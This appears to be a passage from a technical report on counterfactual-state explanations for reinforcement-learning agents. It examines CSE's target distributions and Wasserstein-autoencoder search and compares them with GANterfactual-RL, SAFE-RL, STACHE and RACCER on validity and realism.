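A small edit can still be unrealistic. When the paddle agent outputs (0.786, 0.175, 0.039) for left, stay and right, and the counterfactual action is "right", the rule gives about (0.448, 0.100, 0.452). This is almost exactly the target that the previous section showed that agent can't express. The rule always produces a near-tie between two actions, and some agents may never give those two actions nearly equal probabilities. CSE's Atari agent has enough latent dimensions to express such near-ties, but they could still be rare, or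 wrong for the scene.

Ablation 1 gives very poor images, but its generator receives only the action distribution and can't redraw even ordinary frames. Its failure is therefore consistent with the argument but isn't evidence against hand-edited targets.

Ablation 6 is a much better test because it keeps the encoder and the discriminator. Its images are as good as the full method's, and the edit produces a small but meaningful change in the frame. This suggests that hand-edited distributions don't generally spoil the image.

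This result weakens the argument for mild edits, but the evidence is limited. Olson and colleagues judged these ablations only by example images. They asked people to rate the realism of frames from another ablated model, but its generator takes the latent state z instead of an action distribution, so those ratings don't test hand-edited targets either. The portraits also suggest that small changes are the easiest to draw well.

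Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* that quality is also hard to measure for new combinations of conditions. The standard measures compare generated images with real ones made under the same conditions, and a new combination has no such real images. They propose a score for each generated image that needs only the training data, and report that selecting images by this score preserves real structure better in biological imaging. Nobody seems to have tried anything similar on counterfactual states. However, Atari researchers can often tell from the rules of a game that a screen is impossible.

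There is hardly any evidence on extreme edits. The 2019 paper warns specifically against giving the counterfactual action a probability of 1, but neither that paper nor the 2021 appendix reports feeding a one-hot distribution to the full generator. The experiment would be easy to run by taking a trained CSE model, keeping the encoding of each frame fixed, and increasing α in steps from the agent's own distribution to the one-hot one. If the argument is right, the pictures should get worse as the target leaves the range of the training data, and the decline should come sooner for agents that are rarely certain. To separate the effect of an unrealistic target from that of a large change, the experiment would also need to test the same frames with targets that are equally far from the original but that the agent often outputs.

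One-hot targets probably do some harm, at least for agents that are never close to certain. Work on other generators suggests this but doesn't establish it, and the effect could be anywhere from negligible to severe enough to make the explanations useless.

### Two submarines

The Seaquest frame with two submarines shows that a realistic target may not be enough to produce a realistic state. Olson and colleagues, who first published the frame in 2019, made it with the full method, including the search meant to keep the target close to the agent's actual outputs. If the search worked, the frame was impossible even though the target was typical for the agent.

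Their explanation is that a submarine in each place was the best prediction from the generator's inputs, which fits the way the loss works. The reconstruction loss scores each pixel separately and has no term for the number of submarines. The generator can learn from its training pairs that there is always exactly one, but only because the encoding and the action distribution of a real frame indicate the same position for it. When they indicate different positions, no training pair covers the case, and the generator can match both inputs by drawing two submarines.

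Such a target would be typical but incompatible with the scene. CSE holds fixed whatever information remains in the encoder's 16 numbers, and no one chooses what that is. The game would have allowed a submarine in the new place with everything else on the screen unchanged. But if the encoding still contained the submarine's old position, CSE was holding it there while using a target action distribution that required it to be elsewhere.

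Generators also produce impossible things when their inputs don't conflict. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes diffusion models trained on numbers that cluster around a few separate values. Of 100 million samples from one such model, some fell between neighbouring clusters, where the real data had almost nothing. More training data made these samples rarer. The model had been given no target, so the second submarine could also be an ordinary drawing error.

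If the conflict was the cause, a more typical target wouldn't have prevented it. The encoder would have had to discard the submarine's position, or the search would have had to account for the encoding when choosing the target.

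## Choosing the target distribution through the agent's internal states

CSE doesn't require anyone to write down a target distribution. It changes the agent's latent state and uses whatever action distribution the agent's last layer computes from the changed state. For a screen s and a counterfactual action a', the steps are:

1. Run the screen through the front part of the agent to get the latent state, z = A(s).
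2. Compress z into a shorter vector, the code u₀ = E_W(z). E_W is the encoder of a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE), which Olson and colleagues train on the agent's latent states.
3. Starting from u₀, adjust the code in small steps that make a' more probable, without going too far from u₀. Call the result u\*.
4. Expand u\* into a full latent state with the WAE's decoder, z\* = D_W(u\*).
5. Apply the agent's last layer to get the target distribution, p\* = π(z\*).
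6. Give p\* to the generator together with the encoding of the original screen, s' = G(E(s), p\*).

The WAE's encoder E_W is separate from the screen encoder E and only helps to find the target.

In the paddle game, suppose the agent outputs (0.786, 0.175, 0.039) for left, stay and right, and the user asks about "right". Editing these probabilities by hand gave a near-tie between left and right that the agent can't produce. A search over latent states would instead raise t from −1.5 until it passes 0. At t = 0.1 the agent outputs (0.301, 0.332, 0.367), which favours "right" and, like every output of its last layer, satisfies p(stay)² = p(left) · p(right).

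Any search over latent states gives an expressible target, even without a WAE. The WAE is meant to make the target typical as well.

### Why not search the latent states directly?

In the agent's own latent space, the quickest way to make a' more probable is to add a multiple of its weight vector w(a') and subtract some of the other actions' weight vectors. This direction comes entirely from the last layer and does not depend on which latent states real screens produce, so the search can soon reach 256 numbers unlike any the agent has computed from a game. For the paddle agent, the search could push t to 7, although t stays between −2 and 2 in normal play.

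An autoencoder could prevent this. Its encoder compresses an input into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from the code. If every code decoded to something like a real latent state, a search over codes couldn't produce a very unrealistic one.

Ordinary autoencoders don't have this property. They are trained only to reconstruct their inputs accurately, and *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting codes as chaotically scattered in separate zones, with "holes" in between. Suppose an autoencoder encodes each training example as a single number, with half of the examples between 0 and 1 and the other half between 9 and 10. Its decoder was never trained on a code of 5, so its output there could be anything. A search from 0.5 toward the other group has to cross this gap and may well stop inside it.

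### The loss of a Wasserstein autoencoder

A WAE closes the holes by adding a second term to the loss. Someone first picks a *prior*, a simple distribution such as a Gaussian that the codes should follow. Training then reduces

reconstruction error + λ · (difference between the distribution of the codes and the prior)

where the weight λ is, according to *A Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Autoencoders for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2024), often tuned to the data. If the codes really do follow the prior, they cover the region where the prior has most of its probability, and the decoder has practised everywhere in it.

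The better-known variational autoencoder also uses a prior, but it pushes the code of each example towards the whole prior. The codes of different examples then overlap, which makes them harder to decode. A WAE only requires the codes to match the prior collectively, so different examples can keep different codes.

To measure the difference, CSE uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. Tolstikhin and colleagues use

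k(x, y) = C / (C + ‖x − y‖²)

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD between two distributions P and Q is then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for an average, x and x' are independent draws from P, and y and y' are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. When P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is 0.

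For example, let P be −1 or 1 with equal chances, let Q always be 0, and set C = 2. Two draws from P are equal half the time, with similarity 1, and otherwise lie 2 apart, with similarity 1/3, so their average similarity is 2/3. Two draws from Q are always equal, so their average similarity is 1. A draw from P is always 1 away from a draw from Q, with similarity 2/3. The squared MMD is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 4/3 = 1/3. Both distributions have a mean of 0, so comparing their means would not distinguish them.

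During training, the network estimates these averages from small batches of codes and of draws from the prior. Tolstikhin and colleagues first tried a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/C), which falls so quickly with distance that codes far from the prior hardly affect the loss. With C = 2, two points at a distance of 10 have a similarity of about 10⁻²² under the Gaussian kernel and about 0.02 under the kernel that falls more slowly. Only the second value is large enough to give the network a useful signal for moving such a code toward the prior.

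CSE's WAE takes the agent's latent states as its data. Olson and colleagues give its loss as

L_WAE = (1/N) Σ ‖D_W(E_W(z)) − z‖² + MMD(D_W, E_W)

The last term is unclear, because D_W and E_W are networks and MMD compares distributions. The formula doesn't name a prior either. Olson and colleagues cite the original WAE paper and use its slower kernel, so they probably mean the standard comparison between codes and a prior. But they also write that they measure the MMD in Z, the agent's latent space, which contains neither the codes nor the prior. If they compared decoded vectors with the latent states they came from, the term would largely duplicate the reconstruction error and do little about holes.

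### How well does this close the holes?

Even in the standard form, the codes never match the prior perfectly, and Tolstikhin and colleagues noticed that slight mismatches may affect the quality of what the decoder produces. They trained networks on photographs of celebrities, generated new faces, and scored them on a common measure of image quality where lower is better. The WAE with MMD scored 55, a variational autoencoder scored 63, and a WAE that replaces MMD with a discriminator scored 42. Real photographs scored 2. CSE uses the WAE with MMD, which is more stable than the discriminator version but scored worse on faces.

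The number of dimensions could be a bigger problem. If a code has more dimensions than the data vary in, a deterministic encoder can only place the codes on a thin surface, and Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that such a surface can't match a Gaussian prior. They used 8 dimensions for handwritten digits and 64 for faces. CSE compresses 256-dimensional latent states to 128 dimensions, twice as many as they used for faces. A frame of Space Invaders has a few dozen aliens that move in formation, plus a ship and some bullets, so the agent's latent states may well vary in far fewer than 128 independent ways, which would still leave most of the code space empty.

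The figure of 256 is also in some doubt. Huber and colleagues reused Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders agents and code, and their appendix gives the latent space of those agents as 32-dimensional. If that's right, the WAE for Space Invaders turns 32 numbers into 128, so it doesn't compress anything, and its codes can fill at most a 32-dimensional surface.

Olson and colleagues also argue for using a WAE because it keeps points that are close in the original space close in the code space. This would matter because CSE measures how much it has changed the agent's internal state by the distance between codes. However, the standard loss doesn't enforce this. The reconstruction error compares each latent state only with its own reconstruction, and the MMD compares whole collections of codes. Shuffling the codes without changing their overall distribution, then adjusting the decoder to undo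 the shuffle, would leave the loss unchanged. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the codes of similar latent states will often be close anyway, but that would be just as true of an ordinary autoencoder.

In 2021 Olson and colleagues tested their WAE by having the agent play on decoded latent states, D_W(E_W(z)), instead of the originals. The agent's average score stayed the same, so the WAE keeps most of what the agent needs to play. This matters because a poor reconstruction would have changed the action distribution before the search started.

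But this test only uses codes that come from real latent states, like those the decoder was trained on. The search moves to other codes, which might lie in a hole. The WAE could also greatly distort the probabilities of actions the agent did not choose, including the counterfactual action, without affecting the score. A more direct test would count how many recorded frames have an action distribution close to each target that the search finds.

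### The search and its shortcut

Ideally, the search would solve a constrained problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to a' having the highest probability in π(D_W(u))

It would find the smallest change to the latent code that makes the agent prefer a'. Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, had used a similar search for nearly the opposite purpose, to generate images that were close to the training examples but belonged to none of the known categories, so that a classifier could learn to recognise unfamiliar things. So searching in a latent space doesn't by itself keep the results ordinary.

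The constraint is awkward for gradient descent, because a code either satisfies it or doesn't, and small steps give no hint of progress. Olson and colleagues therefore replace it with a second term:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(u), a'))

The solution to the constrained problem lies just past the point where a' becomes more probable than the other actions. In the relaxed problem, raising the probability of a' beyond that point keeps improving the second term, which is −0.69 when the probability is 0.5, −4.61 at 0.99 and −9.21 at 0.9999, and has no lower bound as the probability nears 1.

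In the 2021 version, the WAE's encoder scales every code to length 1, so all codes lie on a sphere and the squared distance between any two is at most 4. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the second term by 3.91, which nearly offsets a move to the opposite side of the sphere. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9999 lowers the term by 8.52, which more than offsets any move on the sphere.

The total still has a minimum. A continuous decoder on a sphere has bounded outputs, so the probability of a' can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Even off the sphere, the squared distance eventually dominates the total for typical networks, because it grows faster than the scores. But the minimum can lie far beyond the point where a' becomes the most probable action, at a target that is nearly one-hot.

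### Too weak, then too strong

The relaxed objective also behaves oddly along the way. Let g be the score of a' minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. The softmax formula then gives

π(a') = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))  and  log(1 − π(a')) = −log(1 + e^g)

The derivative of the second expression with respect to g is −π(a'), so the pull towards the counterfactual action a' is proportional to its current probability. The pull is weak when a' is unlikely, which is when a strong pull would help the search most, and it keeps growing after a' has become the most likely action.

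For example, suppose that g rises by 6 for every unit of distance the code moves, and that the search takes small steps. If a' starts with a probability of 0.01, the pull is so weak that the distance term cancels it after the code has moved about 0.04, and the search stalls with a' at 0.012. If a' starts at 0.10, the pull is always stronger than the distance term, so the search passes the tie and continues to the far side of the sphere, where a' has a probability above 0.9999.

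| Probability of a' at the start | Distance moved | Probability of a' at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 2 (the maximum on the sphere) | above 0.9999 |

A real decoder won't raise g at a steady rate, and it might never produce a latent state that makes the agent so certain. Large steps could also skip the point where the search would stall. Still, the dependence on π(a') holds for any decoder. The usual alternative, −log π(a'), has the derivative −(1 − π(a')), whose magnitude is large while a' is unlikely and approaches zero as a' becomes certain. That seems better suited to CSE.

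The outcome therefore depends a lot on details that the formula leaves out. The 2019 objective has no weight on its second term to adjust the balance between staying close and favouring a'. Olson and colleagues report minimising it with gradient descent but give no rule for when to stop. The formula also doesn't keep u at length 1. An ordinary gradient step moves u off the sphere, and unless the program rescales it after each step, the decoder receives codes of a length that never occurred in training.

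There is indirect evidence that the program has a stopping rule. Huber and colleagues, who ran the published code, timed how long it took to generate each counterfactual state:

| Agent | Mean time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, normal | 6.180 | 9.727 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Pacman, rewarded for eating power pills | 0.566 | 0.731 |
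| Pacman, standard rewards | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 0.020 | 0.017 |

Search times for the two Space Invaders agents differ by a factor of about 300, and for the normal agent the spread is larger than the mean. A search with a fixed number of steps should take about the same time on every frame, so the program probably continues until some condition holds. The obvious condition is that a' has become the most probable action.

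With that rule, the search would usually stop soon after the tie, which avoids the near-one-hot targets. The targets would then often be near-ties, much like the hand-edited ones in ablation 6, except that they come from a decoded latent state. With a near-tie, the agent may also go back to its original action if the generated frame is even slightly off.

The rule would have trouble with an action that can never rank first. For the paddle agent, a search for "stay" would settle at t = 0 and never meet the condition. A step limit would end the search, but the program should then report that it found no counterfactual state instead of passing the last distribution to the generator.

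### Is the WAE necessary?

In their 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues compare CSE with one simplified version, which removes the encoder, the discriminator and the WAE, and trains the generator to reconstruct the screen from the latent state z alone. To produce a counterfactual state, they adjust z directly by gradient descent until a' is more probable, then pass the result to the generator. The resulting frames are not fully realistic.

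We would expect this from the argument about holes, since z moves freely and the generator receives all of it. But the comparison removes three parts at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the difference. It also changes the generator's input. In the full method, the generator receives only the action distribution that z\* produces, which for Space Invaders is six numbers. A latent state that no screen could produce may still have an ordinary action distribution, in which case the generator's input would not be unusual.

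The same fact limits what the WAE can contribute. The WAE is meant to make the 256 numbers in the latent state realistic, but the method then keeps only the six action probabilities they produce. If the decoder's outputs are varied enough, those probabilities could take almost any values, including rare ones. A realistic latent state therefore helps keep the target typical only to the extent that unusual action distributions come from unusual latent states.

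The ablations in the 2021 appendix give mixed results on whether CSE needs all its parts. Ablation 9 typically produces no change in the frame, which makes it useless as an explanation. Example frames from ablation 10 look the same as those from the full method. This suggests that CSE can do without some of its parts, but the agent may still respond differently to the two sets of frames.

This and ablation 6, in which hand-edited targets gave frames as good as the full method's, together make the case for the WAE rather weak. The reasoning behind the WAE is sound, and it may matter more for agents whose action distributions occupy a small part of the possible range. For the Atari agents, its benefit must be small or hard to see.

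### From a latent state back to a screen

Even if the WAE works perfectly and the search returns a typical latent state, there may be no screen that produces exactly that state. The decoder learned to imitate latent states, and the search doesn't look for an input that would produce the state it finds. The agent also computes its latent state from four consecutive frames, which show how things are moving, but the generator draws only one. A latent state that reflects a bullet moving towards the ship can't be recovered from a single frame in which the bullet could be moving either way.

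The target may also be incompatible with the scene, for example if it is "right" when the paddle is already against the right-hand wall. The search still raises t above 0, and the WAE does not prevent this because positive values of t are common in normal play.

CSE has one safeguard against this: its search starts from the code of the original screen and penalises distance from it. The search therefore tends to find latent states near the original one, which may come from similar screens. But it never uses E(s), so it can't rule out the kind of conflict that may have produced the second submarine in Seaquest.

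In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) offer a design that could reduce such conflicts. They train a variational autoencoder whose single latent space encodes both the agent's observation and variables that describe how its behaviour turns out. They find counterfactuals by following gradients through this space or interpolating towards other cases. Each point represents an observation and an outcome together, so they don't need to combine a separate target with an encoding of the old scene. The space could still have holes, where a code between two familiar ones may decode to an observation that is impossible in the environment.

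CSE's search also can't guarantee that the agent will choose a' on the finished frame, because it checks the agent's preference only at the decoded latent state z\*, before the generator produces the frame. Huber and colleagues suggest this is one reason so few of CSE's frames lead the agent to take the intended action.

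## Methods that constrain the generated state instead

CSE chooses an action distribution first and then generates a frame to match it. Other methods generate the state first. The user specifies only the counterfactual action, the method generates a state intended to make the agent take that action, and the action distribution is the agent's output in that state.

A distribution that the agent computes from an actual input is realistic in two of the four senses, expressible and reachable, even when the input is pure noise. Whether it is also typical for the agent and compatible with the original scene depends on how tightly the method constrains the state.

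### Translating frames between actions

Huber and colleagues built GANterfactual-RL on this idea in 2023. They record an agent's play and group the frames by the action the agent chooses, so a game with five actions gives five groups. To explain why Pacman didn't turn right, they translate a frame from its own group into the "right" group while changing as little as possible. Image researchers had already built networks for similar tasks, such as turning horses into zebras without altering the background. Huber and colleagues adapted one of these networks, StarGAN, which can translate between more than two groups.

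The generator G takes a frame s and a counterfactual action a' and generates a new frame G(s, a'). A discriminator evaluates the new frame with two outputs. D_src(s) scores how real a frame looks, and D_cls(a | s) estimates the probability that the agent would choose action a in that frame. Training combines three kinds of loss.

The *adversarial loss* compares the scores of real and generated frames:

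L_adv = E[D_src(s)] − E[D_src(G(s, a'))] − λ_gp · E[(‖∇D_src(ŝ)‖ − 1)²]

The discriminator learns to make this large by scoring real frames high and generated ones low. The generator learns to make it small by producing frames that score higher. The last term stabilizes training by keeping the score from changing too steeply at points ŝ between real and generated frames.

The *classification loss* has one part for each network:

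L_real = E[−log D_cls(a | s)],  L_gen = E[−log D_cls(a' | G(s, a'))]

Reducing L_real trains the discriminator to predict the agent's actions on real frames, and reducing L_gen trains the generator to produce frames for which the discriminator predicts a'.

The *reconstruction loss* translates a frame to the counterfactual action and back to the original action a, and penalises any difference from where it started:

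L_rec = E[‖s − G(G(s, a'), a)‖₁]

The generator minimises L_adv + L_gen + 10 · L_rec. Only the adversarial loss, L_adv, enforces realism. A meaningless pattern could satisfy L_gen if D_cls happened to associate it with "right", and a generator that left every frame unchanged would satisfy L_rec perfectly.

L_rec does not compare the new frame directly with the original, so it allows any change that the generator G can undo. If G erases a ghost, the new frame must still contain enough information for G to put the ghost back in the right place, which may be one source of the faint artifacts in these images.

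Unlike CSE's generator, the StarGAN generator is trained on frames paired with counterfactual actions, and its losses are computed on the frames it generates from those pairs. Its training therefore includes inputs that specify only an action such as "go right", whereas CSE's generator might not have been trained on anything like the equivalent one-hot distribution.

Training uses the agent only to supply the action for each recorded frame, so the method works with any agent, including those that don't output probabilities. But G learns from D_cls, which only approximates the agent, so a generated frame can change D_cls's prediction without changing the agent's action.

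The adversarial loss pushes the new frame, and with it the agent's action distribution, towards what is typical in the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee this because the discriminator can miss flaws. The discriminator also evaluates each new frame in isolation, so a perfect Pacman screen from a different stage of the game would pass. Compatibility with the original frame depends on the reconstruction loss, and nobody specifies which parts of the scene should stay the same.

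### Cleaning the recordings

Recorded play makes poor training data in some respects, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, agents tend to repeat a few successful routes, and some actions are much more common than others. Huber and colleagues let the agent make a random move one time in five, as in CSE, but discard the frames where it did so. They then remove duplicates and drop frames with the more common actions until all actions are equally common.

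For the Pacman agent with standard rewards, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when these steps were removed, and the share of pixel values that the generator left unchanged fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

Huber and colleagues tested both generators on frames from the cleaned recordings, which gives some advantage to the generator trained on similar data. They also tested the cleaning steps only as a package, so we can't tell which of them helped. Cleaning probably helps, but it isn't necessary for high validity, since their best result came from a Space Invaders agent for which they skipped duplicate removal and balancing to stay closer to the setup of Olson and colleagues.

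Balancing the training data across actions also changes which frames the discriminator learns to treat as typical. If an agent rarely moves down, frames where it does are rare in play but make up a fifth of the balanced Pacman data. This seems reasonable for a method that has to generate such frames, but "typical" then means typical of the balanced data, not of the agent's ordinary play.

### How often the agent takes the intended action

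Huber and colleagues compared the validity of the two methods on three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents:

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | CSE |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Pacman, rewarded for eating power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 0.53 | 0.17 |

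The Pacman agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents had six, so an action picked at random would match the target 20% or 17% of the time. CSE did barely better than chance for four of the five agents. GANterfactual-RL did much better, but still failed on 30% to 54% of frames.

Huber and colleagues give two explanations for CSE's low validity: its losses don't measure which action the agent takes on the finished frame, and they mainly push the compressed codes to be independent of the action. This independence helps show which objects an agent ignores, because those objects stay the same, but it does little to change the agent's choice.

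Neither explanation involves unrealistic target distributions, and the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because GANterfactual-RL differs from CSE in its networks, losses and training data as well as in having no target distribution. Huber and colleagues also didn't measure realism. They report validity, how much of the image changed and how long it took to generate, and a method could do well on all three while generating impossible screens.

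In a Ms Pacman example that Saulières discusses, the agent moves right and the counterfactual action is "left". The frame CSE generates does not contain Ms Pacman. The frame from GANterfactual-RL shows only part of her, so the adversarial loss did not prevent impossible screens either.

The validity figures have another weakness. Like CSE, GANterfactual-RL generates only one of the four frames that the agent needs. To test a generated frame, Huber and colleagues gave the agent a stack of four copies. The agent therefore saw a game in which nothing moved, which is unusual in either game, so the input as a whole was unrealistic even if the frame itself was realistic. This could have raised or lowered validity. One way to find out would be to give the agent four copies of a real frame and count how often it still chooses its original action.

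### Saliency maps and four frames at once

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) criticise this stacking and train a generator that produces all four frames. Their discriminator can then penalise impossible movement as well as impossible images, which is important in their main application, simulated driving.

They also restrict where the generator may make changes. A *saliency map* m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the agent's decision. The generator receives this map with the frames and the counterfactual action, and pays a penalty for changes to pixels that had little influence:

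L_fuse = E[‖(s − s') ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁]

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel with m = 1 costs nothing, while changing one with m = 0 costs the full amount. Another loss trains the generator to predict the saliency map of the new frames. As in GANterfactual-RL, an adversarial loss enforces realism and a reconstruction loss checks the translation back. (The printed formula for the total loss omits the reconstruction term and has a sign that would reward fake-looking frames. These are presumably misprints.)

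SAFE-RL also replaces the imitation D_cls with the real agent, so its classification loss is −log π(a' | s'). This should raise validity, but Olson and colleagues warn that an agent can assign a high probability to the counterfactual action after changes too small for a person to see. A generator trained directly against the agent could learn to make such changes, which would be hard for a discriminator to detect.

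Samadi and colleagues tested the new losses on an agent driving on a highway:

| Losses added | Validity | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 78% |
| Saliency prediction only | 95% | 77% |
| Penalty for changing uninfluential pixels only | 81% | 55% |
| Both | 100% | 58% |

The penalty mainly helps with compatibility, because it gives the method an explicit rule for what to hold fixed, which CSE lacks. But a saliency map shows what mattered for the original decision, and a counterfactual may need a change somewhere else. For example, an empty lane might have no influence until a car appears in it. The penalty discourages such a change but doesn't forbid it, and some of SAFE-RL's examples add cars.

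Samadi and colleagues also ran CSE and GANterfactual-RL, with three agents per environment. The ranges below cover the three agents:

| Environment | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

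On the two games that Huber and colleagues used, Samadi and colleagues' results reverse theirs. CSE has the highest validity, and GANterfactual-RL does worse than it did in 2023. The two studies used different agents, and Samadi and colleagues tried several sizes for CSE's networks, so neither set of results depends on the methods alone.

CSE's success is also misleading. Samadi and colleagues found that it had overfitted in these two games and was generating repeated scenes. In the extreme case, a generator could store one screen per action and return it regardless of the original frame. Its validity could be 100%, and every screen could be real and typical for the agent, but it would explain nothing about the original frame, so compatibility has to be a separate requirement.

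The examples from the other environments show more familiar errors. In Pong, CSE drew two paddles (presumably for the same player, as the game already has one on each side) and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. On the highway, GANterfactual-RL moved a car off the road. SAFE-RL's images look better in these examples, but Samadi and colleagues report only a marginal improvement on standard measures of image realism. For one Space Invaders agent, SAFE-RL scored far worse than CSE on one such measure (7.13 against 0.18, where lower is better).

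### Encoding the scene and the outcome together

The variational autoencoder of Yeh and colleagues uses a single code z to redraw the scene and predict the outcome of the agent's behaviour. This avoids the conflict between inputs that may have caused CSE to generate a second submarine.

The network predicts the agent's estimate of future reward, its confidence (from the entropy of its action distribution), and the "riskiness" of the situation, meaning the gap between the best and worst results the agent expects from its available actions. It does not predict actions, so a user can ask what would make the agent more confident, but not why it didn't turn right. The same design should work for actions if the network also predicted them.

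The interpolation search starts at the original scene's code and moves towards the code of the most similar recorded scene with the desired outcome. It stops as soon as the predicted outcome has changed enough. The gradient search does not need a recorded scene as a target.

To deal with holes in the space, Yeh and colleagues add a *plausibility adjustment*. Autoencoders tend to remove unusual features when they reconstruct an image, which means that a strange scene changes more than an ordinary one. Yeh and colleagues decode z into a scene, encode and decode that scene again, and measure the difference:

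anomaly(z) = difference between dec(z) and dec(enc(dec(z)))

They then move z in the direction that makes this difference smaller.

The main test used a scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 600 queries per method. To decide which scores counted as anomalous, Yeh and colleagues labelled 4,176 scenes by hand, looking for mistakes such as half-drawn units or second copies of unique buildings. A threshold on the anomaly score agreed with their labels on 95% of the scenes they had set aside for testing. They compared the jointly trained network with one that had learned only to redraw observations, with outcome predictors added afterwards:

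| Search method | Training of the code | Anomalous scenes | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | joint | 46 | 97% |
| Gradient | observations only | 107 | 81% |
| Interpolation | joint | 4 | 67% |
| Interpolation | observations only | 69 | 44% |

Joint training more than halved the number of anomalous scenes for the gradient method and nearly eliminated them for interpolation. Removing the plausibility adjustment raised the count only from 46 to 48 for the gradient method, but from 4 to 20 for interpolation.

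This is the best evidence that encoding scene and outcome together reduces impossible scenes, including the duplicates that CSE sometimes produces. But "valid" here means that the network's own predictor outputs the desired outcome. Yeh and colleagues didn't test the agent on the new scenes, so 97% isn't comparable with the validity of the Atari methods. The anomaly score comes from an autoencoder, and the adjustment directly reduces the quantity that the score measures.

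The design makes a state more likely to be typical and compatible but guarantees neither. The gradient method stays close to the original scene, differing from it by 83 on average, while the nearest suitable recorded scene differs by 1,746 on the same measure. However, the method can change parts of the scene that a user wanted to keep.

### Searching states without drawing them

In simple environments, a method can work without a generator. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state by a short list of variables. In its taxi game, these are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the total change in the numerical variables plus the number of other variables that differ.

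The search starts at the original state and checks which action the agent chooses in every state one step away, then two, and so on. It continues outward only from states where the agent still chooses the original action. This is enough to find every closest counterfactual, because the earlier states on a shortest path to one are closer to the start, so the agent must still choose the original action in them.

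The search also yields the *robustness region*, the connected set of states around the original in which the action stays the same. For a well-trained taxi agent about to pick up a passenger, this region had 3 states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. For a decision to drive south, the region had 125 states.

STACHE looks for any change of action. Searching for a change to one particular action would take longer, because the search would have to continue through states where the agent chooses some third action. The exact search is already slow when the robustness region is large, and Elashkin and Grumberg use a shortened version for such cases. The method also doesn't carry over to Atari screens, because raw pixels would make poor variables.

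STACHE has perfect validity because it queries the agent on every state it returns. It also does well on one part of compatibility, since it changes as little as possible and the user decides what counts as a variable. But Elashkin and Grumberg point out that the game's dynamics may never lead to these states. The agent's action distribution in such a state is reachable in this reference's sense, because an input yields it, but it may not be typical.

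*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead searches by playing the game. It tries sequences of actions from the original state in a copy of the environment and keeps the states in which the agent then chooses a', so every result is a state the game can produce. (The paper calls this "reachability" and measures it by the number of actions needed, but this report uses the term differently.) The search favors sequences that are short, that the agent is likely to follow, and that reliably lead to a' when the environment has some randomness. Favoring likely sequences makes typical states more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

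Gajcin and Dusparic compared this with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls can only stand in the middle column. They counted a state as realistic if it had an agent and a dragon and obeyed this rule. For a fully trained agent, 76% of the states GANterfactual-RL produced were realistic, and validity was 0.58. For an agent with a tenth of the training, the figures were 47% and 0.55. Gajcin and Dusparic think a poorly trained agent's somewhat random choices make the groups of states hard to tell apart.

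In the other game, Frozen Lake, all of GANterfactual-RL's states counted as realistic, but a state only had to contain the agent and the goal. Their validity was 0.46 for the trained agent and 0.20 for the other. RACCER's states were always valid and realistic because its method guarantees this. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images.

In the dragon game, RACCER returned no counterfactual state for 123 of 500 queries. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never have taken the counterfactual action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to go left. Returning nothing is correct for these queries, just as the paddle agent should get no counterfactual state for "stay". GANterfactual-RL returned a state for every query.

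### Four methods on a bike-sharing network

Gajcin and colleagues published a software library called EARL in 2026 and used it to compare GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER. In the comparison, an agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system. Its input is 38 numbers, including the weather and the bikes at each station, and it chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move. The researchers counted any different decision as a counterfactual because there were too many possible actions to ask about each one.

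The original RACCER builds a tree of possible futures. RACCER-Advance also looks forward from the current state, but it finds action sequences with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different actions the agent could have taken to arrive at another decision now.

A state was plausible if it satisfied three conditions at every station: the station held no more bikes than its capacity, it lent out no more than its capacity, and its shortage was smaller than its capacity. The results for 100 important decisions were:

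| Method | Plausible states | Time per state | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | under 0.001 s | 0.69 |
| RACCER | 100% | 191 s | 0.31 |
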